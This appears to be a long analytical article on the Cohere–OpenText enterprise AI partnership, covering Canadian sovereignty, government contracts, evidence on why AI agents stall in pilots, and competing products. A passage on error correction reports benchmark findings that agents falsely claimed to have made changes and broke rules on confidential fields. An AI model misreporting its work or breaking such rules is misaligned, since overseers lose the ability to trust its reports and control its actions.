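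Jenkins's point about capacity raises an objection to the whole stack, including his own company's part. If Canada should worry about anyone with the capacity to control things inside the country, it should worry about Nvidia's chips and investors with voting rights. Carney's government answers that Cohere will expand its computing capacity at home, but much of that spending will probably go to Nvidia, which would add foreign chips rather than replace them. A more convincing reply is that chips a ministry owns are much harder to take away than a service it rents. A minority investor can influence a company's plans but can't ordinarily read its customers' files.

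The last objection is that Ottawa shouldn't favor one company. Scott attributes it to unnamed policy specialists and reports that the stake is probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company. It is nearly as large as the sum the government recently promised to all of Canadian venture capital. The government describes the stake as commercial, and AI minister Evan Solomon replies that there will be more investments of this kind, so other companies may also receive them.

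Solomon's reply doesn't resolve the conflict of interest in federal purchasing. Ottawa is now both a customer and a shareholder of Cohere, so any further contract could raise the value of its shares. It had already bought North licenses for one department without a competition, in a contract that CanadaBuys' *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* values at $965,790. Open competitions that state which kinds of sovereignty a department needs would reduce the conflict and let Cohere win on grounds its rivals could check.

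## Whether better data moves agents from trial to daily use

Shannon Bell says the partnership should move agents "from pilot to production", implying that organizations keep agents in trials because the agents lack governed data. She told TechNX that clients need agents that can "reason over trusted information".

Suppose the hospital with the glove contract has tried an invoice-checking agent for three months and won't extend it to all its suppliers. If poor data is the reason, the hospital could make the agent good enough for daily use just by organizing its contracts. But other problems could be the cause, and better data would do little to fix most of them.

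| Possible cause | What the hospital would notice | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Wrong answers trace back to missing, outdated or unlabeled contracts | Capture, labels and version histories |
| Unreliable model | Wrong answers even when the agent had the right clause | A stronger model or more checking |
| Cost | The agent costs more than the staff time it saves | Cheaper models or spending limits |
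| Unclear responsibility | No manager will answer for payments the agent checked | A named person for each decision |
| Poorly chosen task | Suppliers rarely overcharge, so there is little to find | A different task |
| Staff resistance | Clerks recheck every invoice by hand | Training and a say in how the agent works |

Worry about leaks can also stop a project, however good the data is.

### Cohere's count of AI tools

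McLauchlan writes that many companies use AI only for basic tasks such as searching and summarizing, and cites Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), a study in which 2.6 percent of nearly 700,000 AI tools carried out an occupational task. The study came out two weeks before the partnership.

In May 2026, Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 public MCP servers in seven directories. Each tool is a single function, such as "search invoices". Cohere matched each tool to the closest task in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Cohere then used a language model to judge whether the tool carries out that task from start to finish. Tools that only inform a person, or that handle one step of a process a person coordinates, didn't count. About 18,000 tools, or 2.6 percent, passed.

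Cohere's results for the remaining tools are more varied than McLauchlan's description of them as just providing information. Some only keep agents running, for example by managing their sessions. Many others do a piece of work smaller than any task in O*NET. Such pieces make up 693 of the 1,136 categories into which Cohere sorted the unmatched tools. An agent can combine these tools. A tool that finds a contract, one that compares prices and one that drafts a letter would each fail Cohere's test, but an agent with all three could check the hospital's invoices.

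Cohere also couldn't count tools that companies build for their own systems and never publish. A bank's agents could work on thousands of loan files a day without adding to the total. Counting private tools couldn't reduce the number of matching tools, but it could lower their percentage. Cohere nevertheless calls 2.6 percent a floor because its count can only miss tools. If companies had another 300,000 private tools and 1 percent of them performed whole tasks, the combined share would fall to 2.1 percent. If 10 percent did, it would rise to 4.8 percent. Cohere expects the missing tools to lean toward back-office work that O*NET describes, which makes a higher share more likely. The language model may also have wrongly passed some tools. The human check Cohere describes covered 120 categories of unmatched work, not the tools that passed.

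A count of tools doesn't measure use either. An earlier study by Stein, *How are AI agents used?* (2026), estimated use from downloads. According to Cohere, software and IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools in that study and 90 percent of the downloads. Private business use is hard to see even for AI suppliers. Google analyzed 14.65 million interactions with its Gemini models, but Axios' *Google* (2026) notes that the analysis left out Gemini Enterprise and Workspace because Google keeps no logs for them.

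Cohere's study offers only indirect evidence about why agents stall. Experts' judgments of what AI can do predicted which occupations had tools, but workers' wishes did not. This suggests that developers build what is technically feasible, whether or not staff want it. The study doesn't explain why a hospital with such a tool would leave it in a trial.

### What organizations report

The best Canadian figures come from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). In April and early May 2026, the agency surveyed a random sample of 21,105 businesses and received 9,251 responses. It found that 19.2 percent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, up from 12.2 percent a year earlier and 6.1 percent in 2024. Of the businesses using AI, 28.2 percent used "virtual agents or chat bots", which is about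 5 percent of all businesses. That category includes simple website chatbots, so it is a poor measure of how many businesses run agents that take several steps on their own.

Among all businesses, 13.4 percent named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier to using AI, 10.6 percent named cost, and two in five said AI wasn't relevant to them. Privacy and security worried 30 percent of businesses with at least 100 employees, which are more like OpenText's customers. The release gives no figure for poor data, so we can't tell from it how data compares with other barriers.

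In the third quarter of 2026, 25.2 percent of businesses planned to use AI within a year, according to HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook*, up from 14.5 percent in Statistics Canada's survey of summer 2025. A majority, 52.7 percent, still had no such plans, according to *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026).

Many early users of AI have had disappointing results. In a June survey by the accounting and advisory firm BDO, 46 percent of Canadian business leaders were experimenting with AI without a meaningful return, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI not yielding meaningful return for nearly half of business leaders* (2026). In December, Global News' *‘Not a magic wand’* reported a Deloitte survey in which 23 percent of businesses using AI had seen their costs fall. Both firms sell advice on AI, and neither headline figure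 shows what caused the results.

Workers' answers suggest that daily use depends partly on the choice of task. In Statistics Canada's first survey of AI in the workforce, 56 percent of people who didn't use generative AI said it didn't apply to their jobs, and a quarter of those who did use it applied it to almost no tasks (Friesen, 2026, *StatCan’s first AI workforce survey*). Some of these workers might find more uses for AI if it could reach their employer's records, so the answers don't rule out a data problem.

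The most direct evidence comes from people who build agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Its main results are based on 86 systems in use or in a pilot. Asked for their biggest challenge, 38 percent of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, speed and the ability to handle more users. Data and model integrity came next, along with connecting and testing systems.

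That result ranks reliability ahead of data, but only 29 respondents answered the question, so 38 percent means 11 people. The survey also covered only agents that had reached at least a pilot. It would have missed a hospital that gave up earlier because nobody could find its contracts, which could make data look less important than it is. Builders may also have counted wrong answers caused by outdated records as reliability problems.

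Cost is less well supported as an explanation, since teams told Pan and colleagues that running an agent cost little compared with the pay of the nurses or engineers it helped. Responsibility is harder to dismiss. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study of practitioners, a senior AI lead said that approving data access by hand "didn't work before" and would work even less well with agents. That raised the question of who is accountable when an agent acts for someone. Governed data can show who owns a record, but a manager still has to accept responsibility for what the agent does with it.

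### Experiments with better and worse data

Experiments that change the data but keep the same model can separate these causes better than surveys can. One such test, *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), asked agents questions about a large collection of documents. The best agent answered 48.1 percent correctly when given the whole collection as ordinary PDF files. The best score rose to 60.9 percent when agents received only the pages that held the answer, and to 66.9 percent when software from the data company Databricks converted those pages into clean text.

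Better data therefore removed a little over a third of the errors. The agents still got a third of the questions wrong when they had the right pages in a readable form, which is about the best any archive can provide. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher in all three conditions.

Finding the right pages gets harder as an archive grows. In *MExAS* (2026), agents asked to find all the documents of a certain kind did worse on a large collection than on a sample of 100 documents. This is partly because relevant documents are rarer in a large collection, so an agent has more chances to pick a wrong one. OpenText's labels could help by letting an agent search only the glove supplier's signed contracts.

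Besanson (2026), in *SARC-DQ*, tested what happens when a record is out of date but looks normal. An agent had to order stock, and the best quantity depended on the unit price, which was stale in some runs. The agent saw the price but not its date, and about 60 percent of the affected runs ended in an order that was wrong enough to cost money. Besanson tried four Anthropic models that differed about fifteenfold in price. With the cheapest model, 60 percent of the defects led to wrong orders, compared with 62 percent for the most expensive, and none of the four models flagged a problem with the data.

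Besanson then compared two automatic checks. One read only the contents of the records and missed every stale price. The other could also read their dates and caught them all. Neither noticed when the units changed without warning, as when a price per box replaces a price per case. Besanson gives an upper limit on the share of actions that go wrong:

ερ(1 − ds)

Here ε is the chance that a record has a serious defect, and ρ is the highest chance that such a defect leads to a wrong action. The check catches the defect with probability d, and the system then finds a correct replacement with probability s. If 10 percent of the hospital's prices are stale and ρ is 60 percent, up to 6 percent of its orders will be wrong. If d and s are both 90 percent, that limit falls to about 1.1 percent.

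This is the strongest experimental support for OpenText's side of the argument, though it comes from one simple task, and Besanson deliberately withheld the dates from the models. A strong model might well question a price if it could see that the price was four months old. The experiment shows that labels have to reach the agent or a check that runs alongside it. An organization could arrange that without buying OpenText's software.

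Outdated context can be worse than none. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents used software with incomplete documentation. Those without experience of the software succeeded in 63 percent of tasks, and those with valid experience succeeded in all of them. After the software changed, agents with experience of the old version succeeded in only 23 percent. Complete documentation didn't fully solve the problem. In one case, an agent used a field's old name, "attendees", even though its instructions called the field "guests". This matters for North 2 because its agents can keep information between sessions. If the hospital changes its invoice form, someone has to delete what the agents remember about the old one, and OpenText's version labels on the contracts won't do that.

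### How errors add up

Errors build up over an agent's steps, just as they do when software prepares a document for the archive. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 20-step task correctly about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 95 percent per step, the figure is only about 36 percent.

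Human approval can recover much of this loss. If a reviewer catches and corrects a share c of the errors, the chance that a step ends up right rises from p to

p + (1 − p)c

With p at 95 percent and c at 80 percent, this gives 99 percent, and the 20-step task is back at 82 percent. But a clerk who checks all 20 steps might as well do the job herself. If she instead checks after every five steps, and still catches and corrects 80 percent of the faulty batches, each batch is right about 95 percent of the time, and all four are right about 83 percent of the time. Four reviews are then about as effective as 20, provided she is as good at spotting errors in a batch of five steps as in a single step, which may be optimistic.

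Builders already work roughly this way. Pan and colleagues found that 68 percent of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent take fewer than five. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the choice as a calculation in which an organization sets the reliability it needs, then looks for the cheapest pattern of human reviews that reaches it. An agent with imperfect data and an imperfect model could therefore go into daily use if the reviews cost less than the work it saves.

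An agent can also correct some of its own errors. If the 95 percent agent noticed and repaired half of them, it would finish 60 percent of 20-step tasks rather than 36 percent. But it needs some sign that a step went wrong. An empty search result is one, but a stale price looks the same as a current one. In *Experience Rot*, the software accepted the outdated entries and the agents reported the tasks as done. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), every model tested sometimes claimed to have made a change it hadn't. This happened in 290 of the 918 runs in which agents broke a rule. Better records wouldn't stop these false claims, so the hospital would need software that checks whether the change took place.

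The formula can also be too pessimistic, because real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the only error is a wrong end date in 5 percent of contracts. Every step that uses the date fails for those contracts, but the other 95 percent go through. Running the agent again won't help, since it will find the same wrong date. Correcting the record fixes every later task that uses it, which is a good reason to spend money on data before adding more reviews.

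### What the strongest models manage

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

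Agents in this test receive the brief and files for each project, so they don't have to search a disordered archive. Success rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year without any improvement in the data, which is evidence against the idea that agents mainly lack better data. However, the projects include design and video work, so the score doesn't predict how well an agent would check invoices.

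An agent that scores well can still fail when it repeats the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured reliability partly by whether agents behave the same way on repeated tries and cope with small changes. It found that reliability improved far less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. A hospital that asks its agent each question only once during a trial could easily miss this gap.

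The Remote Labor Index scores are for some of the strongest models, not Cohere's. Command A+ scores far below Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, so customers who use Command A+ in North should expect more errors unrelated to the data. But good data may help a weaker model more. In *OfficeQA Pro*, the lowest-scoring agent, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rose from 18.1 to 46.6 percent when given the right pages in clean text, a larger gain than the best agent's.

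A customer can find out which problem it has before paying for a large data project. *TILES* (2026) compares models that have no company documents, models that receive the 25 best-matching passages, and agents that search on their own. The hospital could run the same comparison on 200 old invoices and add a version where a clerk picks the right contract documents. If the agent does well with the clerk's documents but badly with its own search, the hospital should work on its records. If it does badly with both, better records won't be enough. The hospital should repeat the test before moving the agent to another department, because in the Era benchmark, models that never broke the rules on patient records often broke rules when handling confidential fields.

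## Who is buying, and what else they can buy

A hospital that tests agents on its old invoices could include several suppliers' products in the same test, so Cohere and OpenText have to compete even for customers that already keep their records in OpenText's systems. The government purchases of Cohere's products disclosed so far are small, and none is for the joint product.

### What each company gains

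The partnership gives Cohere access to OpenText's customers. A young company can spend a year or more on meetings, security reviews and trials before a ministry or bank buys anything, and OpenText has already been through this with its clients. As a rough illustration, if 1 percent of OpenText's 120,000 clients each spent as much on North as one federal department does now, about C$966,000 a year, they would together pay C$1.16 billion a year, or about US$826 million.

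Cohere's annual recurring revenue reached US$240 million in 2025, against a target of US$200 million, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*. The figure comes from an investor memo that CNBC obtained, and Cohere declined to comment on it. Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income projected over a full year, so Cohere received less than that during 2025. According to the memo, revenue also grew more than 50 percent each quarter. At exactly 50 percent for four quarters, it would have grown about fivefold, from roughly US$47 million.

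The 1 percent scenario is generous, since many of OpenText's clients are smaller than a federal department and OpenText will presumably want a share. But even 120 such clients, or 0.1 percent of the total, would add about a third to Cohere's 2025 figure, before OpenText's share.

OpenText gains models and an agent platform that it doesn't have to build. It is much bigger than Cohere but is growing slowly, if at all. Its revenue for the quarter to 30 September 2026 was US$1.24 billion, down 4.0 percent from a year earlier, and its earnings per share were unchanged at $1.05, according to Griffin (2026), in *Open Text (NASDAQ:OTEX) Downgraded by Wall Street Zen to “Hold”*. Both figures were slightly better than analysts expected. Griffin doesn't mention Cohere or AI sales, and the joint product can't have contributed to these results because it isn't on sale yet.

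OpenText's cloud business is doing better than the company as a whole. Cloud revenue was US$485 million in the September quarter of 2025 (OpenText, 2025). By the June quarter of 2026 it was US$503 million, up 6.0 percent from a year earlier and a little over a third of total revenue (OpenText, 2026). But total recurring revenue, which also includes support fees for installed software, rose only 0.2 percent in that quarter, so support fees must have fallen 4 to 5 percent.

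This decline gives OpenText a reason to offer agents even if it earns little from North. Customers on old versions of its software might upgrade to get an agent their staff want. Antoun said in August that OpenText's plans for the current fiscal year included "deepening reach through ecosystem partners".

It would be expensive for OpenText to build competitive models itself. OpenText reported US$122 million of free cash flow in the June quarter, and its chief financial officer, Steve Rai, named debt reduction as one of this year's priorities. Cohere is trying to raise up to C$7 billion in its current funding round alone.

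Success would matter much more to Cohere than to OpenText. The 120 clients in the example would pay about US$83 million a year, less than 2 percent of OpenText's annual revenue even if OpenText kept all of it. Investors value Cohere at US$20.5 billion, more than three times OpenText's market value of US$6.0 billion, although OpenText has around 20 times Cohere's revenue on the latest figures for each. Investors evidently expect Cohere to grow very fast, and for that it will need many new customers.

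### What governments have bought so far

Cohere's public-sector arrangements in Canada include both purchases and agreements to explore, which commit nobody to buy anything.

| Arrangement | Kind | Value | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Services Canada, November 2025 | Purchase | C$339,000 for one year | Command A model for the CANChat assistant |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), March 2026 | Purchase | C$965,790 for one year | North for up to 1,400 staff |
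| Communications Security Establishment | Purchase | Secret | Secret |
| Federal memorandum, August 2025 | Agreement to explore | No commitment to buy | Possible uses in federal departments |
| Québec memorandum, June 2026 | Agreement to explore | No commitment to buy | Workshops and discussions |

CANChat is the federal government's in-house version of ChatGPT. About 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up by February 2026 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant*). Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, pays a flat fee for one running copy of Command A, the predecessor of Command A+. The fee comes to about $29 a year per registered employee, and the cost per person falls as more join, until the department needs a second copy.

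Cohere is one of several suppliers to the government, even within CANChat, where users can choose between its model and others from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Shared Services suggests Cohere's model for generating text and running agents, and OpenAI's GPT-5 for research that takes several steps. The contract's fee is less than 0.02% of the $2.17 billion that the department planned to spend on federal IT in the same fiscal year.

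The contract with ISED, the federal innovation department, is a better guide to demand for the joint product because it covers North. According to *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (Hemmadi, 2026), staff are to use the platform for search, summaries, drafting, decision support and automating tasks. The department has about 5,900 employees, so the 1,400 seats would cover almost a quarter of them. North costs about $690 per user a year, or $57 a month, if all the seats are in use, and twice that if only half are.

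ISED tried North before buying it. Its in-house AI group held a workshop with Cohere in May 2025, and its IT unit then tested the platform. The department was already using a Cohere model in ParlBrief, an application that transcribes and summarizes parliamentary committee meetings.

The award notice, CanadaBuys' *PR22111*, lists "Exclusive Rights" as the government's reason for buying the licenses without a competition. This presumably means that only Cohere can sell North, and doesn't rule out other products that could do the same work. The contract ends on 30 March 2027, around the time Cohere and OpenText hope to launch. Whether ISED renews it, and for how many people, will be some of the best public evidence of whether civil servants find North useful. A renewal would be more informative if ISED also published how often people use North.

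The two contracts with published values total C$1.3 million, about 0.4 percent of Cohere's reported recurring revenue. Hemmadi lists Bell Canada, the bank RBC, the Saudi telecommunications company STC Group and the American hospital software company Ensemble Health Partners among North's other major clients.

Québec hasn't bought anything under its agreement. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* that the memorandum is "exploratory", has no financial implications and isn't a contract. She suggests the province may want to define a project better before buying, since its healthcare software contracts have run over budget. Such agreements sometimes lead to sales. The federal government signed its memorandum with Cohere in August 2025, licensed Command A three months later and bought North the following March.

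OpenText may help with federal sales. Shared Services approved a short list of generative AI suppliers that included OpenText, Microsoft and IBM but not Cohere, though it planned to reopen the list in spring 2026 so that Cohere and others could qualify. If the joint product fits the terms of OpenText's approval, a department might be able to buy it faster than it could buy North from an unlisted supplier.

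### Other partners on both sides

OpenText doesn't need Cohere to offer customers another company's agents, because it also has a partnership with Google, which competes with Cohere to supply them. The Google agreement, announced in November 2025, connects OpenText's private cloud to Google's sovereign cloud (OpenText, 2025). People using Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for workplace agents, can already reach Content Aviator, so OpenText customers can combine Google's agents with their own records.

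Cohere also reaches customers through an alliance with PwC, which is global but starts in Canada and is built on North and Cohere's search models. PwC and Cohere will help clients choose uses for AI, connect it to "trusted enterprise data and systems" and set up controls, according to WebWire. That work overlaps with OpenText's part of the joint product. A client that keeps its records in an OpenText competitor's system could presumably hire PwC to connect North to those records without buying anything from OpenText.

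HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, will build systems around North for customers in Canada and Germany. It will start with insurance, financial services and manufacturing, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany*. One planned use is checking insurance claims against rules that differ between jurisdictions. The companies announced these plans on 17 November 2026 without naming a customer, a contract value or a start date. HCLTech had already told investors about the signed partnership in October, so the two announcements concern one deal.

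Constellation Research reports that Dell includes North in its package for running AI on a customer's own premises, and ITDigest reports that Bell offers it as part of its AI Fabric. If SAP's planned service is included, a buyer may be able to get North through six partners, as well as from Cohere itself. A ministry could compare quotes from several of them to see how much it would be paying for North and how much for the partner's services.

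### What a ministry or bank could buy instead

For many organizations, the easiest alternative is an agent suite from Microsoft or Google, which may already run their email and shared files. Hemmadi reports that many federal public servants already have access to Microsoft Copilot. Since Content Aviator also works inside Copilot, a ministry could keep its archive in OpenText's software and use Copilot to answer questions about it. Cohere would then have to persuade the ministry to pay for a second agent platform.

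Microsoft launched Copilot for its office programs in 2023 at US$30 per user a month, and Google launched the standard edition of Gemini Enterprise at the same price in 2025. That is about C$42, compared with the C$57 ISED pays for North. The comparison is rough, because list prices change, large customers negotiate discounts, and Copilot also requires an office subscription. ISED's price includes maintenance and support, but the award notice doesn't mention computers, which may cost extra.

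Microsoft and Google both have data centers in Canada, but they are American companies, so a ministry using their services would have less sovereignty than one running North on its own machines. A department that uses Copilot for ordinary office work might still want North for the files it can't put in an American company's cloud. It would then need far fewer North licenses than it has employees.

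Hyland is OpenText's closest competitor among the alternatives, because it also manages documents and other records. Hyland (2026) announced in June that its context engine was generally available. It also announced software to coordinate agents, a "control tower" to oversee them, and ready-made packages for banks, insurers, governments and hospitals. The context engine was therefore available at least half a year before Cohere and OpenText expect to release their product.

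Hyland published no prices with the announcement, but a buyer can use its forecasts to estimate how much the system could cost and still be worthwhile. Hyland projects that its accounts payable agents will cut the cost of handling an invoice by up to 60 percent and pay for themselves in six months. For example, a hospital that handles 50,000 invoices a year at $6 each spends $300,000. A 60 percent cut would save it $180,000 a year, so the system would have to cost $90,000 or less, including setup, to pay for itself in six months. At twice that price, it would take a year. Because these savings are only projections, the hospital should ask to speak to customers who have measured theirs.

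Oracle approaches the problem through databases and business applications. Its AI Data Platform will use an agent to study a customer's databases, software and documents and draft an ontology, a formal description of the organization's terms, rules and relationships. The customer's own experts then correct and approve the draft, according to *Oracle adds AI data platform tools for enterprise governance* (Lagonsin, 2026). For the hospital, an ontology could define what counts as a supplier and how an amendment relates to a contract. Oracle also plans a registry that records who owns each agent and what the agent may do.

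Oracle expects to release these features within 12 months of its announcement on 29 October 2026, so some may arrive after Cohere and OpenText's product. The platform would suit a bank that already keeps its accounts in Oracle's databases, but would probably appeal less to a ministry whose main difficulty is 30 years of scanned letters.

An organization can also assemble the parts itself, as the federal government did with CANChat. Public servants first developed the assistant in 2023 and have since added models from several companies without replacing it. The newer Command A+ has an open license, so Shared Services could in principle switch to it from the Command A model it has been renting and pay only for computers and any support it wants.

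The main cost of building is staff. Suppose a ministry needs five engineers at $150,000 each to build and maintain an agent platform. With 1,400 users, that is $536 per user a year before computing costs, which is not much less than ISED's $690, and the ministry is responsible for every fault. With 14,000 users and the same team, it falls to $54, although serving that many people would probably take more engineers. Building therefore makes more sense for a whole government than for one ministry.

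The table compares the options. For the joint product, the entries on location and models assume that it keeps the choices North offers now.

| Option | Data location | Choice of model | Published price | Hardest part to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere and OpenText | Customer's machines or a hosted cloud | Cohere's or the customer's own | None yet | The archive, with its labels and legal holds |
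| Microsoft or Google | Supplier's cloud, with data centers in Canada | Microsoft offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models; Google relies mainly on Gemini | US$30 per user a month at launch | Email, files and sign-in from the same supplier |
| Hyland | Buyers should ask about Canadian hosting | Buyers should ask | None with the June launch | The archive |
| Oracle | Oracle's cloud for projects with its new support service | Staff can reach agents through ChatGPT or Claude | None with the October announcement | Databases and the ontology built on them |
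| Own assembly | Wherever the buyer chooses | Any | No license fee for Command A+ | The engineers who understand the system |

### The cost of leaving

A low first-year price can be misleading if a customer can't afford to leave when the price rises. The cost of leaving differs between North and OpenText.

To replace North, a customer would have to rebuild its agents on another platform, reconnect them and test them again. Suppose a department has 60 agents, and moving each one takes 40 hours at $80 an hour. The move would cost $192,000. If the department pays about what ISED does, a competitor that charged 20 percent less would save it $193,000 a year, so the move would pay for itself in about a year. Connections that use MCP should take less work to move.

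Leaving OpenText is harder because the customer has to move its records as well as replace the software. If it transferred 10 million documents and 99.9 percent arrived with the right labels and permissions, 10,000 would be wrong. Some could be contracts that no longer show which amendment is in force, or sealed medical reports that anyone can now open. The customer might have to keep the old and new archives running for months while staff check the transfer.

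Organizations that already use OpenText face this cost whether or not they buy the joint product, so adding North barely increases it. A hospital that uses Hyland would have little reason to move millions of records to OpenText just to get Cohere's agents, since it could connect North to its existing archive. The partnership is therefore more likely to sell agents to OpenText's current customers than to win OpenText many new ones.

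Before signing, a customer should ask for the right to export its records with their labels, permissions and version histories in a format that other software can read. It should also ask for its agents' instructions and logs. Separate prices for North and the archive would help too, since the customer could then replace North without renegotiating the archive contract.
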